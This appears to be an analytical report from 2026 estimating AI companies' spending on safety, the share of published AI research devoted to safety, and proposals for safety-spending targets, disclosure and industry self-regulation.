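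Anthropic's public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. The Indian Express reported its main figures for the first half of 2026: $16.3 billion in revenue, $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure, and an operating loss of $693 million. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion. The newspaper did not give a figure for safety spending.

Tom's Hardware divides the costs in the public filing into three main groups: serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. There is no separate group for safety. Safety research presumably falls under R&D, but screening customers' requests for misuse may count as a cost of serving them. If so, an investor couldn't work out Anthropic's total safety spending from a detailed breakdown of either group alone.

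### An estimate in dollars

Anthropic's figure of 6% of R&D compute allows a rough estimate of its spending. The result depends on how much of the $8.95 billion went to R&D:

| Assumption about R&D | R&D compute | 6% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all compute | $4.48 billion | about $270 million |
| Tom's Hardware's minimum, 66% | $5.93 billion | about $360 million |
| Everything except paying customers, 73% | $6.57 billion | about $390 million |

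The first row borrows OpenAI's split from 2025. The second is better for Anthropic because it is based on the company's own accounts.

Every row depends on two assumptions, that the July week was typical and that safety researchers used chips of average cost. If safety's share in a normal week were 4%, the middle estimate would fall to about $240 million, and at 8% it would rise to about $470 million.

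None of these figures includes salaries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic had 300 safety staff, each costing $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads. They would add $150 million over six months, bringing the total to about $510 million, or 3% of operating costs. If there were 119, which is Glass.ai's figure, they would add about $60 million at the same cost per person.

Anthropic spent about $3.1 billion on marketing and on fees to the partners that resell its models, judging by the margins that Tom's Hardware calculated. That is nearly nine times the $360 million for safety. But safety spending has probably grown quickly. Anthropic's R&D compute cost at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, and 6% of that would be $72 million, so safety spending could have grown fivefold even if its share stayed the same.

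Anthropic could afford to spend more. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, thezvi reports, so a full year of safety compute at the estimated rate would use about half a percent of its reserves. Chips are scarcer than money for the company, which typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more if it needs extra compute sooner.

The shortage also means that the accounting cost of safety compute understates what Anthropic gives up. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it had sold the chip time used for safety research at the same rate, it would have earned about $2.4 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because the company might have had to cut prices to sell so much more, and some research chips may not suit customers' work. Still, Anthropic could be giving up several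 times the $360 million accounting cost.

Some safety measures reduce a company's revenue without appearing as spending. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reported. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over the nine months, and third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion.

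Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so catching them sooner would reduce its income. Not every violation is dangerous, since breaches of commercial terms could include unauthorised resale. But if a quarter of this revenue came from harmful uses, giving up that share promptly would cost more than the estimated cost of safety compute for the first half of the year.

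### Funding outside the companies

Company budgets are only part of the total, because philanthropies and governments also pay for safety research, much of it at universities and nonprofits. Companies give grants too, and a grant to a university could be counted twice, once in the company's spending and again in the university's.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki article from EA Crux Project, estimates worldwide spending on AI safety at about $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in AI capabilities at more than $100 billion, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 or 150 to 1. According to the article, these figures depend heavily on the definition of safety spending. Another model on the same site starts from current safety spending of about $500 million, which would make the ratio about 200 to 1.

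The worldwide range looks too low for 2026 if it is meant to include companies' own research. Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost about $710 million a year at the estimated rate, enough to reach the bottom of the range without counting salaries, grants or other companies. If OpenAI moved 5% of all its compute to safety, that would be another $2.5 billion a year, which is twice the top of the range. The $100 billion for capabilities is also a minimum. OpenAI alone has committed to spending half that much on compute this year, though some of it is for serving customers.

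Anthropic's wealth could eventually increase funding for outside safety researchers. The company recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If that means 5% of the whole company, the shares would have been worth about $48 billion at its May valuation of $965 billion. That is dozens of times the wiki's estimate of the world's annual safety spending. But the money could just as easily go to medicine or education, so the fund shouldn't be counted as safety money unless it makes grants for AI safety.

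### Ratios such as 2,000 to 1

People who want to show how little the world spends on AI safety often express it as a ratio. The figures already discussed produce very different ones:

| What the ratio compares | Other work to safety |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D compute, one week of July 2026 | 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic's total compute, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 24 to 1 |
| Staff at four developers, March 2026 (Glass.ai) | 28 to 1 |
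| Worldwide investment and safety spending (EA Crux Project) | 100 to 1 or 150 to 1 |

The worldwide ratio is higher partly because it compares investment with annual spending. Investment includes data centres and chips that companies will use for years, often to serve customers, while much of the money for safety goes on salaries and grants. The worldwide total also includes companies that build AI products or infrastructure and do little safety research.

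The higher ratio of 2,000 to 1, which is also popular, doesn't fit what the companies have revealed. If Anthropic's $710 million a year were the only safety spending in the world, that ratio would require $1.4 trillion a year of spending on AI development. Adding OpenAI's possible $2.5 billion would raise the total to more than $6 trillion. The ratio could be right only for a much narrower kind of safety spending, such as grants to independent researchers, and anyone who quotes it should say which kind they mean.

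A ratio of total spending to safety spending is misleading if the two figures cover different periods. By Tom's Hardware's count, Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, spread over about ten years. Its safety compute is an estimated $360 million over six months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a misleading ratio of more than 2,200 to 1.

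## What share of published AI research is about safety?

About 2% of the world's AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, according to a Georgetown University project that defines safety broadly. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures cover different years, venues and kinds of research, so they don't conflict. But they are weak evidence of how much effort AI companies put into safety. A company can publish its safety research while keeping its capability research secret, and it can build safeguards into a product without writing a paper about them.

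### The Emerging Technology Observatory's count

The 2% figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a Georgetown research centre. ETO counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 (*The state of global AI safety research*) and about 1.2 million AI articles in total for the same years (*The state of global AI research*). Those rounded numbers give 2.5%, so the 2% is approximate.

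ETO searches a database of journal articles, conference papers and preprints, and counts those with an English title or abstract. It defines safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This covers alignment and monitoring, but also unwanted bias, explaining a model's decisions, and coping with corrupted data. A paper on removing racial bias from a credit-scoring system would count, but a paper that simply makes AI more accurate would not, nor would most privacy research.

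ETO trained a classifier to identify safety research among 1.2 million articles. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on keywords, text patterns or dates, and used the rules to label a larger set of articles for training. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73% of the articles the classifier flagged in testing were about safety, and it flagged 80% of all the safety articles in the test.

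If those rates held for the whole database, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out. About 22,000 of the 30,000 flagged articles would be about safety, and the true total would be around 27,500. But ETO took some of its hand-labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety was probably more common among them than in AI research generally. The rarer safety articles are, the larger the share of flagged articles that will be false positives. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 1.17 million articles that aren't about safety, nearly 12,000 of the 30,000 would be mistakes.

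People also disagree about what counts as safety research. When a second researcher independently labelled 256 of the articles, their labels agreed with the first researcher's only 75% of the time.

There is little reason to suspect that ETO chose its method to produce a low figure, because its broad definition makes the field look larger. Semafor did report that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is a prominent advocate of AI safety and might welcome evidence that the field is small.

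ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the count to about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, which was still about 2% of AI research. Safety's share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, because safety research grew by 315% and AI research as a whole by 121%. The 2% figures don't show this increase because each combines six years.

ETO's latest data suggest that about 3% of AI articles published from 2019 to 2024 were about safety. ETO has not published this percentage, which is calculated from its country figures. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. By the same figures, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors, though the database has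 poor coverage of research published in Chinese.

Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from changes to the database. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on where authors work and a wider classification of research fields. These changes appear to affect the article counts. The previous update implied about 13,500 American safety articles from 2018 to 2023, more than the 11,829 in the new data, even though ETO says American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

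### Papers at the main conferences

The second measurement covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the conferences where machine-learning researchers most want to present their work. They accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published in 2026, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted for their main programmes since 2019. It put each paper in one of four classes:

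1. AI safety, meaning the risks of frontier models and of models that don't do what people intend;
2. truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI;
3. ethics and fairness;
4. general capabilities.

The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the first class.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
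| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers probably don't distort the 2026 figure much, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

The largest increase came between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models a popular subject of research. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how researchers describe their work. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it might count a 2024 paper on making models harder to fool as safety because the abstract mentions the dangers of chatbots, but count a similar 2019 paper as reliability. But such changes alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 9 papers to 999.

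Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by training models to be aligned, with 457. Few papers cover some of the dangers that matter most in companies' safety frameworks. Only 55 test for dangerous capabilities, and three deal with biological risks. Researchers may have good reasons not to publish details of biological risks, but the 8.3% still covers a rather different mix of work from the one the frameworks call for.

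The authors admit that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They don't give an error rate comparable to ETO's, but they have published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, so others can check individual decisions. Their count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which they say make up a large part of safety work. They therefore regard the count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the safety field as a whole.

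Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers from all eight years, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Even if none of these papers overlap, they make up about a tenth of the total, so the rising share is weak evidence about the three companies.

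### How 2% and 8.3% can both be right

The years explain most of the gap. ETO's 2% includes several years when few people worked on safety, while the 8.3% is for 2026 alone. Over similar years, the conferences actually have the lower share:

| Years | ETO, all AI research | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2023 | about 2% | 0.9% (from 2019) |
| 2019 to 2024 | about 3% (calculated) | 1.9% |
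| 2026 | no figure | 8.3% |

The conferences' share is lower over those years partly because the two sources define safety differently. ETO counts work on fairness and explaining decisions as safety research, while the conference study puts much of that work in separate classes. Under ETO's definition, the conference study's shares would be higher in every year.

The choice of venues probably has the opposite effect. ETO's total includes much applied research, such as nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about 10% of the total. A paper on finding tumours in scans adds to that total but is unlikely to be about AI safety. The conferences focus on how machine learning itself works, and a larger share of that research could plausibly concern safety.

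The count can vary greatly with the definition of safety research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. It then used the AI model Claude to filter these, keeping only those that Claude classified as safety research with high confidence. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, compared with the 56,000 that ETO's data imply for 2019 to 2024. The citation method misses work with few citation links to the original 350 papers, but much of the difference arises because ETO includes research that many people in the safety field wouldn't consider part of their field.

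The 2% figure is probably out of date, but 8.3% is too high for AI research as a whole unless safety research has grown as quickly in medicine, robotics and other applied fields as it has at the conferences.

### Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The third measurement, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026), covers the companies' own publications. In January 2026, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title alone how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety if the model put that probability above 50%, and then fitted a smooth curve to each company's safety share over time.

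| Company | What Finke counted | Safety's share over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts, 2016 to 2025 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, 2023 to 2025 | Rising slightly |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts, 2021 to 2025 | Falling clearly |

Finke charts the estimates as curves with 90% confidence intervals. The companies' intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. OpenAI published an average of about six of these posts a year, so a few more or fewer on safety could noticeably change its curve.

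Finke warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two. DeepMind's share comes from a paper index, which lists much of what its researchers produce, while the other shares come from company blogs, which present work the companies want the public to notice. Finke therefore thinks DeepMind's share is closer to the share of time its researchers work on safety. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with chatbots, which lowers its safety share even if its language-model researchers work on safety as much as their rivals do.

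The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggests that the company's product teams may have started publishing more. Anthropic also posts much of its alignment research on a separate website, which the count apparently missed. If more of its safety work moved there over time, safety's share of the posts on its main blog would fall even if its researchers were doing as much safety work as before.

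Finke nevertheless concludes that Anthropic's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work around 2023, and that people judging current output might rank it level with OpenAI. The data are too weak to support this, because they cover only what appeared on two company blogs, and a short post counts as much as a year-long project.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers split the credit among those institutions. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

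These shares are far higher than ETO's partly because they are shares of generative AI research only, which excludes most of the applied research in ETO's database. The companies' 16% is also well above the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic gave to safety in one week of July 2026, and the 3.4% of staff that Glass.ai found working on safety at four developers. The figures cover different companies and periods, but we should expect a gap in this direction if companies publish safety work more readily than other research.

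### What companies keep secret

Selective publication can change a company's apparent share a great deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 research projects and 100 of them are about safety, so the true share is 10%:

| Safety projects published | Other projects published | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 2% | 74% |
| 10% | 50% | 2% |

A company that moved from the second row to the third would double its published safety share without doing any more safety work. This could explain some of the rise Finke found at OpenAI.

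Some evidence suggests that companies favour safety research when they decide what to publish. In 2023 Anthropic said it had focused on releasing safety research that would be valuable to the whole AI community. Companies have a good reason to keep methods for training stronger models secret, because competitors could use them too. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that managers had delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including work with sensitive information about its Gemini models. Strauss and colleagues also found that DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

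But companies also hold back safety work. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research showing weaknesses in Google's models or in OpenAI's. Outsiders would have particular reason to want such research, since it could reveal risks that a company would prefer not to publicize.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It gives several reasons why the companies might have done more safety research than they published. Publishing the details of a safeguard could help people get around it. Some safety methods also make products better, so publishing them would help rivals. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique,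 but it also makes chatbots more useful. Staff may also sometimes not want to spend time writing a paper.

Much of the safety work on products is even harder to see. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, though companies use filters on products with millions of users. They consider this a serious gap because outsiders can't learn from or check unpublished work. That loss is real, but the number of papers doesn't show how many engineers build and maintain the filters. ETO's company figures have the same limitation. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

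## How should the safety share be measured, and how much would be enough?

A company could truthfully report that safety gets 2% or a third of its spending, depending on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. A percentage is of little use unless the company also publishes the categories behind it. In 2023, a group of leading scientists proposed the best-known target, at least a third of AI research budgets. They made a good case that safety needs far more money than it gets, but gave no calculation to support a third rather than a fifth or a half.

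### One company, many safety shares

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year, with $6 billion going to R&D and $4 billion to serving customers:

| Activity | Part of | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | R&D | $200 million |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | R&D | $200 million |
| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | R&D | $400 million |
| Security for model weights and internal systems | R&D | $200 million |
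| Training on human feedback | R&D | $1 billion |
| All other R&D | R&D | $4 billion |
| Filters that catch misuse by customers | Serving customers | $400 million |
| All other service to customers | Serving customers | $3.6 billion |

The company could define safety as the first row alone, or add other kinds of work one at a time:

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of R&D | Share of all spending |
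|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $200 million | 3% | 2% |
| Also tests for dangerous abilities | $400 million | 7% | 4% |
| Also monitoring and security | $1 billion | 17% | 10% |
| Also training on human feedback | $2 billion | 33% | 20% |
| Also misuse filters | $2.4 billion | not applicable | 24% |

The last row has no R&D share because the filters are part of serving customers. Dividing the $2.4 billion by R&D spending would give 40%, which would be misleading because R&D spending doesn't include the filters.

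The safety share jumps most when it includes training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This training makes a model more useful as well as safer, so Dean and Larsen would not count it as safety, while Anthropic would count it only if staff judged that it mainly served safety.

Another way to classify mixed work is to ask whether a company that cared only about revenue would have paid for it. Such a company would pay for most feedback training, because customers don't want a chatbot that ignores their instructions, so counting that training as safety spending shows little about what a company gives up for safety. But the test requires guessing what the company would otherwise have done, and profitable safety work can protect people as well as any other kind. A narrow definition that excludes profitable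 work is better for judging a company's priorities, while a broad one better reflects how much protection the public gets.

Monitoring and security also protect the public, so leaving them out would be odd. But the cost of monitoring rises with the number of agents a company runs. If the company's monitoring costs doubled and nothing else changed, the share of R&D in the third row would rise from 17% to 22%, even though the company did no more safety research. Monitoring and security should therefore have their own lines.

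The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in spending or compute. An interpretability team with many researchers and few chips will have a larger share of spending than of compute. Spending is fairer for comparing whole programmes because it covers both people and chips, although outsiders may find compute easier to check.

A one-year reporting period is long enough to smooth out the effect of individual training runs. Dean and Larsen propose a report every two weeks, which would make it easier to see whether a company cuts safety work when it is rushing to finish a model. Companies could easily publish both, because the annual figure is the total of the shorter ones.

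### The call for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI. Insurance Journal (2023) reported on the first version in October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, and the journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

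The list of problems is broad and includes making AI honest, making it reliable in new situations, understanding how it works, reducing its biases, testing it for dangerous abilities, and defending society against cyberattacks and biological threats that AI makes easier. In the invented company, most of the first four rows would probably count, or about 17% of R&D. If the company also counted feedback training as a way of ensuring ethical use, it would already meet the target.

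Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons for such a large share:

- Developers can't solve these problems just by using more computing power to train bigger models, and the problems are unlikely to go away as models improve.
- Researchers have done comparatively little work on many of them, so more work may bring progress. The authors cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.
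- Being unprepared for the largest risks would cost far more than preparing too early.

These are good reasons for a large increase from a few percent, but they would support a target of 20% or 40% just as well. The authors also describe a third as "comparable" to companies' funding for AI capabilities. If the other two thirds all went to capabilities, however, safety would get only half as much. They may have assumed that some R&D serves neither purpose, or they may have meant "comparable" loosely. If all of a company's R&D went to either safety or capabilities, equal funding would mean giving safety half.

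A group of Chinese and Western scientists made nearly the same demand that month, at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In a statement quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D". They also asked government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and nonprofits in at least the same proportion. Their version is somewhat stricter for companies because it mentions only AI safety, not ethical use.

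The two statements are not independent support for the figure, because the four people who convened the meeting also co-wrote the *Science* paper. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the conveners as Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), emphasized independent audits and ways to verify companies' safety claims.

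Other industries don't provide a better number. Drug companies spend heavily on clinical trials, but the trials test both whether a drug works and whether it is safe, and the companies can't sell the drug without them. Bengio and colleagues recommend that AI developers copy the safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, from aviation and medical devices. They don't take a spending share from those industries.

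Devoting a third of R&D compute to safety would be demanding for a frontier developer, but not impossible. For Anthropic, it would have cost about $2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly $360 million it probably spent. The extra $1.6 billion is about 10% of its revenue for the period. If Anthropic had moved that compute from capability research, its costs would not have risen, but its next models would probably have arrived later.

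### Targets for compute

In 2026 the debate moved from research budgets and pledges to compute and possible laws. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for ways to slow frontier development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government require each company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if the rule worked.

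| Proposal | Safety's minimum share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogue on AI Safety, 2023 | One third | AI R&D spending |
| Bengio and colleagues | One third, including ethical use | AI R&D budget |
| AI Futures Project | About 25%, starting near 5% | All compute |

A target of 25% of all compute is much more demanding than a third of the compute left after serving customers. If a company used 70% of its compute to serve customers, devoting 25% to safety would take 83% of the remainder. The proposals were offered as tentative after less than a week of work, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

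They also point out that any fixed share slows progress most while models are still fairly weak, but they think extra time would be most valuable later, when models are both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. They would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep it below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

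A limit on risk is closer to what the public cares about, but it requires assessors to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. The authors also worry that it would give companies too little reason to fund long-term research. A spending minimum could encourage that research even if a risk limit were the main requirement.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that governments define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous enough to act on, rather than set a permanent safety share. A company that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids a large cost if the danger never appears. But safety research can take years, so funding that starts only after the threshold is crossed may come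 too late. Fist and colleagues partly address this by recommending that other preparations begin now.

None of these proposals specifies where the compute for safety should come from. Gan (2026) built an economic model of that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model's company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking them from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research is finished and its chips can serve customers.

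In Gan's main example, once capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, the company gives up less by taking extra safety compute from that research than from serving customers. Gan notes that at least 73% of one developer's compute spending goes to things other than paying customers, which matches Anthropic's accounts. Under Gan's model, a company like that would probably do better to take the extra safety compute from capability research. A safety target set as a share of R&D spending encourages this more than one set as a share of all compute, because a company could meet the latter by serving fewer customers.

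Gan also estimated how much extra safety compute might reduce the risk of catastrophe. If customers gave up about two months' worth of services and the company spent the compute early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk were lower. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than a forecast.

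The argument for spending early is more useful than the percentages, because knowledge gained early can protect people throughout the later, more dangerous period. It is also a reason to worry about starting the minimum at 5%, as the AI Futures Project proposes so that little harm would result if companies used all of that compute for capability research. A regulator would have to weigh the harm from delaying safety work against the risk of setting a high target before it could tell whether companies were meeting it honestly.

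### Would more money make AI safer?

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training huge models, as Infobae reported. This is a good reason not to expect equal shares of compute, but a weaker argument against a safety target for the whole R&D budget, which a company could also meet with salaries and outside grants. Some safety work, such as big experiments and better monitoring of models in use, does need a lot of compute. A low share also doesn't show that safety researchers have enough compute, as the complaints from OpenAI's Superalignment team about chips suggest.

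The supply of skilled people is a more serious limit in the short term. A company that raised its safety share from 6% to a third in a few months might put the extra resources into poor projects. But AI companies already employ thousands of able researchers and engineers who could move to safety work, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff. AI agents may also do more of the research, which would make chips a partial substitute for people. That would help less with research on controlling AI, because people would still need to check the work of agents they don't fully trust. Raising the target over several years would deal with much of this problem.

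Even with enough people, each extra dollar may achieve less than the one before. Gan's main example assumes that capability research speeds up with the square root of its compute, so four times as much compute makes it only twice as fast. If safety research followed the same rule, a company that raised safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to a third would give safety research 5.6 times as much compute but make it only about 2.4 times as fast.

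However, under the same rule of diminishing returns, cutting capability research from 94% of R&D compute to 67% would slow it by only about 16%. Diminishing returns are therefore also a reason to move compute away from a programme that already has most of it. How much compute to move depends on how much harm the extra safety research would prevent, and nobody has measured that well enough to calculate an ideal share.

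Relabelling is a harder problem, because a target gives companies another reason to do it. In the invented company, reclassifying feedback training doubled the safety share of R&D. The AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capabilities, and a regulator would know much less about that research than the company does.

Its solution is to make companies publish the code and results of all research done with compute that counts towards the safety minimum. A company could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This gives the company a reason to classify its work honestly, and no one has to judge the purpose of every experiment.

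Publication could also make the research less useful, because a company might avoid revealing its best methods by running safety experiments on older code that differs from the code behind its products. The AI Futures Project would allow approved exceptions to publication, with auditors seeing the full records. It also suggests an alternative in which the work stays private and auditors check that it is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights. This would protect secrets better, but it would bring back much of the difficulty of judging mixed work.

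### What companies would have to publish

Business Today reported Anthropic's acknowledgement that the industry has no standard method for these measurements. To make companies comparable, a standard disclosure would need at least the following:

1. Total spending, R&D spending and compute, in amounts as well as percentages. The compute should include rented and idle chips, along with the rates for converting different chips into a common unit.
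2. Separate figures for safety research, tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, security and misuse filters.
3. A separate figure for work that serves both safety and capabilities, with examples and the rule for classifying it.
4. Figures for short periods, such as two weeks, and for the whole year.
5. An estimate of the error, including discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
6. Descriptions of a random sample of the projects that the company counts as safety.
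7. A signed statement from an outside auditor about what it checked and what the company withheld.

The separate categories matter most because they would let readers choose their own definition of safety work instead of relying on the company's preferred total. Readers could, for example, decide whether to count feedback training.

Dean and Larsen describe compute records that could support such a report. The company would log the chip type and chip-hours of every job. Research jobs would also have a named owner and a link to the code and data, so an auditor could trace a percentage back to individual experiments.

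They also suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random but with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute outside capability research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If they used only 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the description, so an auditor should be able to inspect the project itself.

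A company could also avoid the rules by doing capability work on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they have not done this. They suggest that companies include the report first in the safety framework that California law requires, and later in financial filings.

Their more thorough auditing plan is meant to limit the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large change, such as the cut in capability research from 66% to 20% of compute in their example. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than Anthropic's estimated safety share of roughly 4%. An audit designed to verify a slowdown might be too imprecise to show whether a company had raised its safety share from 4% to 8%.

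The auditor also needs the right to tell readers whether the company removed information and whether any findings depend heavily on it. METR had this right for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. A safety-share report should need fewer redactions, because yearly totals for broad categories would reveal much less to competitors than details of how a company speeds up its research.

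## What are the arguments for letting the industry govern itself?

Some defenders of self-regulation argue that it is adequate, because customers and courts already punish unsafe products and companies understand their own systems better than a regulator could. Others argue that government regulation would be worse. They fear it would lock in bad practices, help China catch up, shield the largest companies from competition, or give politicians too much power. Someone could accept all of these objections and still think the companies' own rules protect people poorly.

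The objections are strongest against an agency that must approve each model before release, and much weaker against a law that makes companies publish their safety rules or report serious incidents. The best-known defenders of self-regulation mostly want some government action too.

### What the main defenders want

| Person | What companies should do | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
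| Donald Trump | Police themselves | Enforce existing law |
| David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI | Accept responsibility for safety | Avoid creating an agency that approves models |
| Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia | Hold back products they aren't sure are safe | Apply existing law, and add to it where needed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Set their own pace | Pass a federal law and test models, but not require approval |
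| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Compete on trust and use outside evaluators | Use early access to models to protect infrastructure |

After six companies signed the White House accord, Trump told reporters "They're going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). He also said "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But in June, his administration put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of new AI models, the Associated Press reported.

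Huang's public position changed the most. In January 2023 he said that society still had to develop legal norms for AI (The Star, *Nvidia CEO says AI will need regulation, social norms*, 2023). In June 2026 he told the Associated Press that AI needed government regulation and safety standards. In mid-September he told a technology conference "We don't need any new laws" (Business Today, *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*). Two days later he said that lawmakers could add new laws to the existing ones when needed (Stanciuc, *Regulate the products*, 2026). He may have meant that AI needs no special laws for now, but that is hard to reconcile with what he said in June. NVIDIA has since announced his resignation.

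Altman supports self-regulation only in part. In June he urged Congress to fund AI testing by the Commerce Department and reject mandatory approval before release (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). In July he said he supported federal legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). In September he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). These positions are compatible because a company can restrain itself while it waits for a law.

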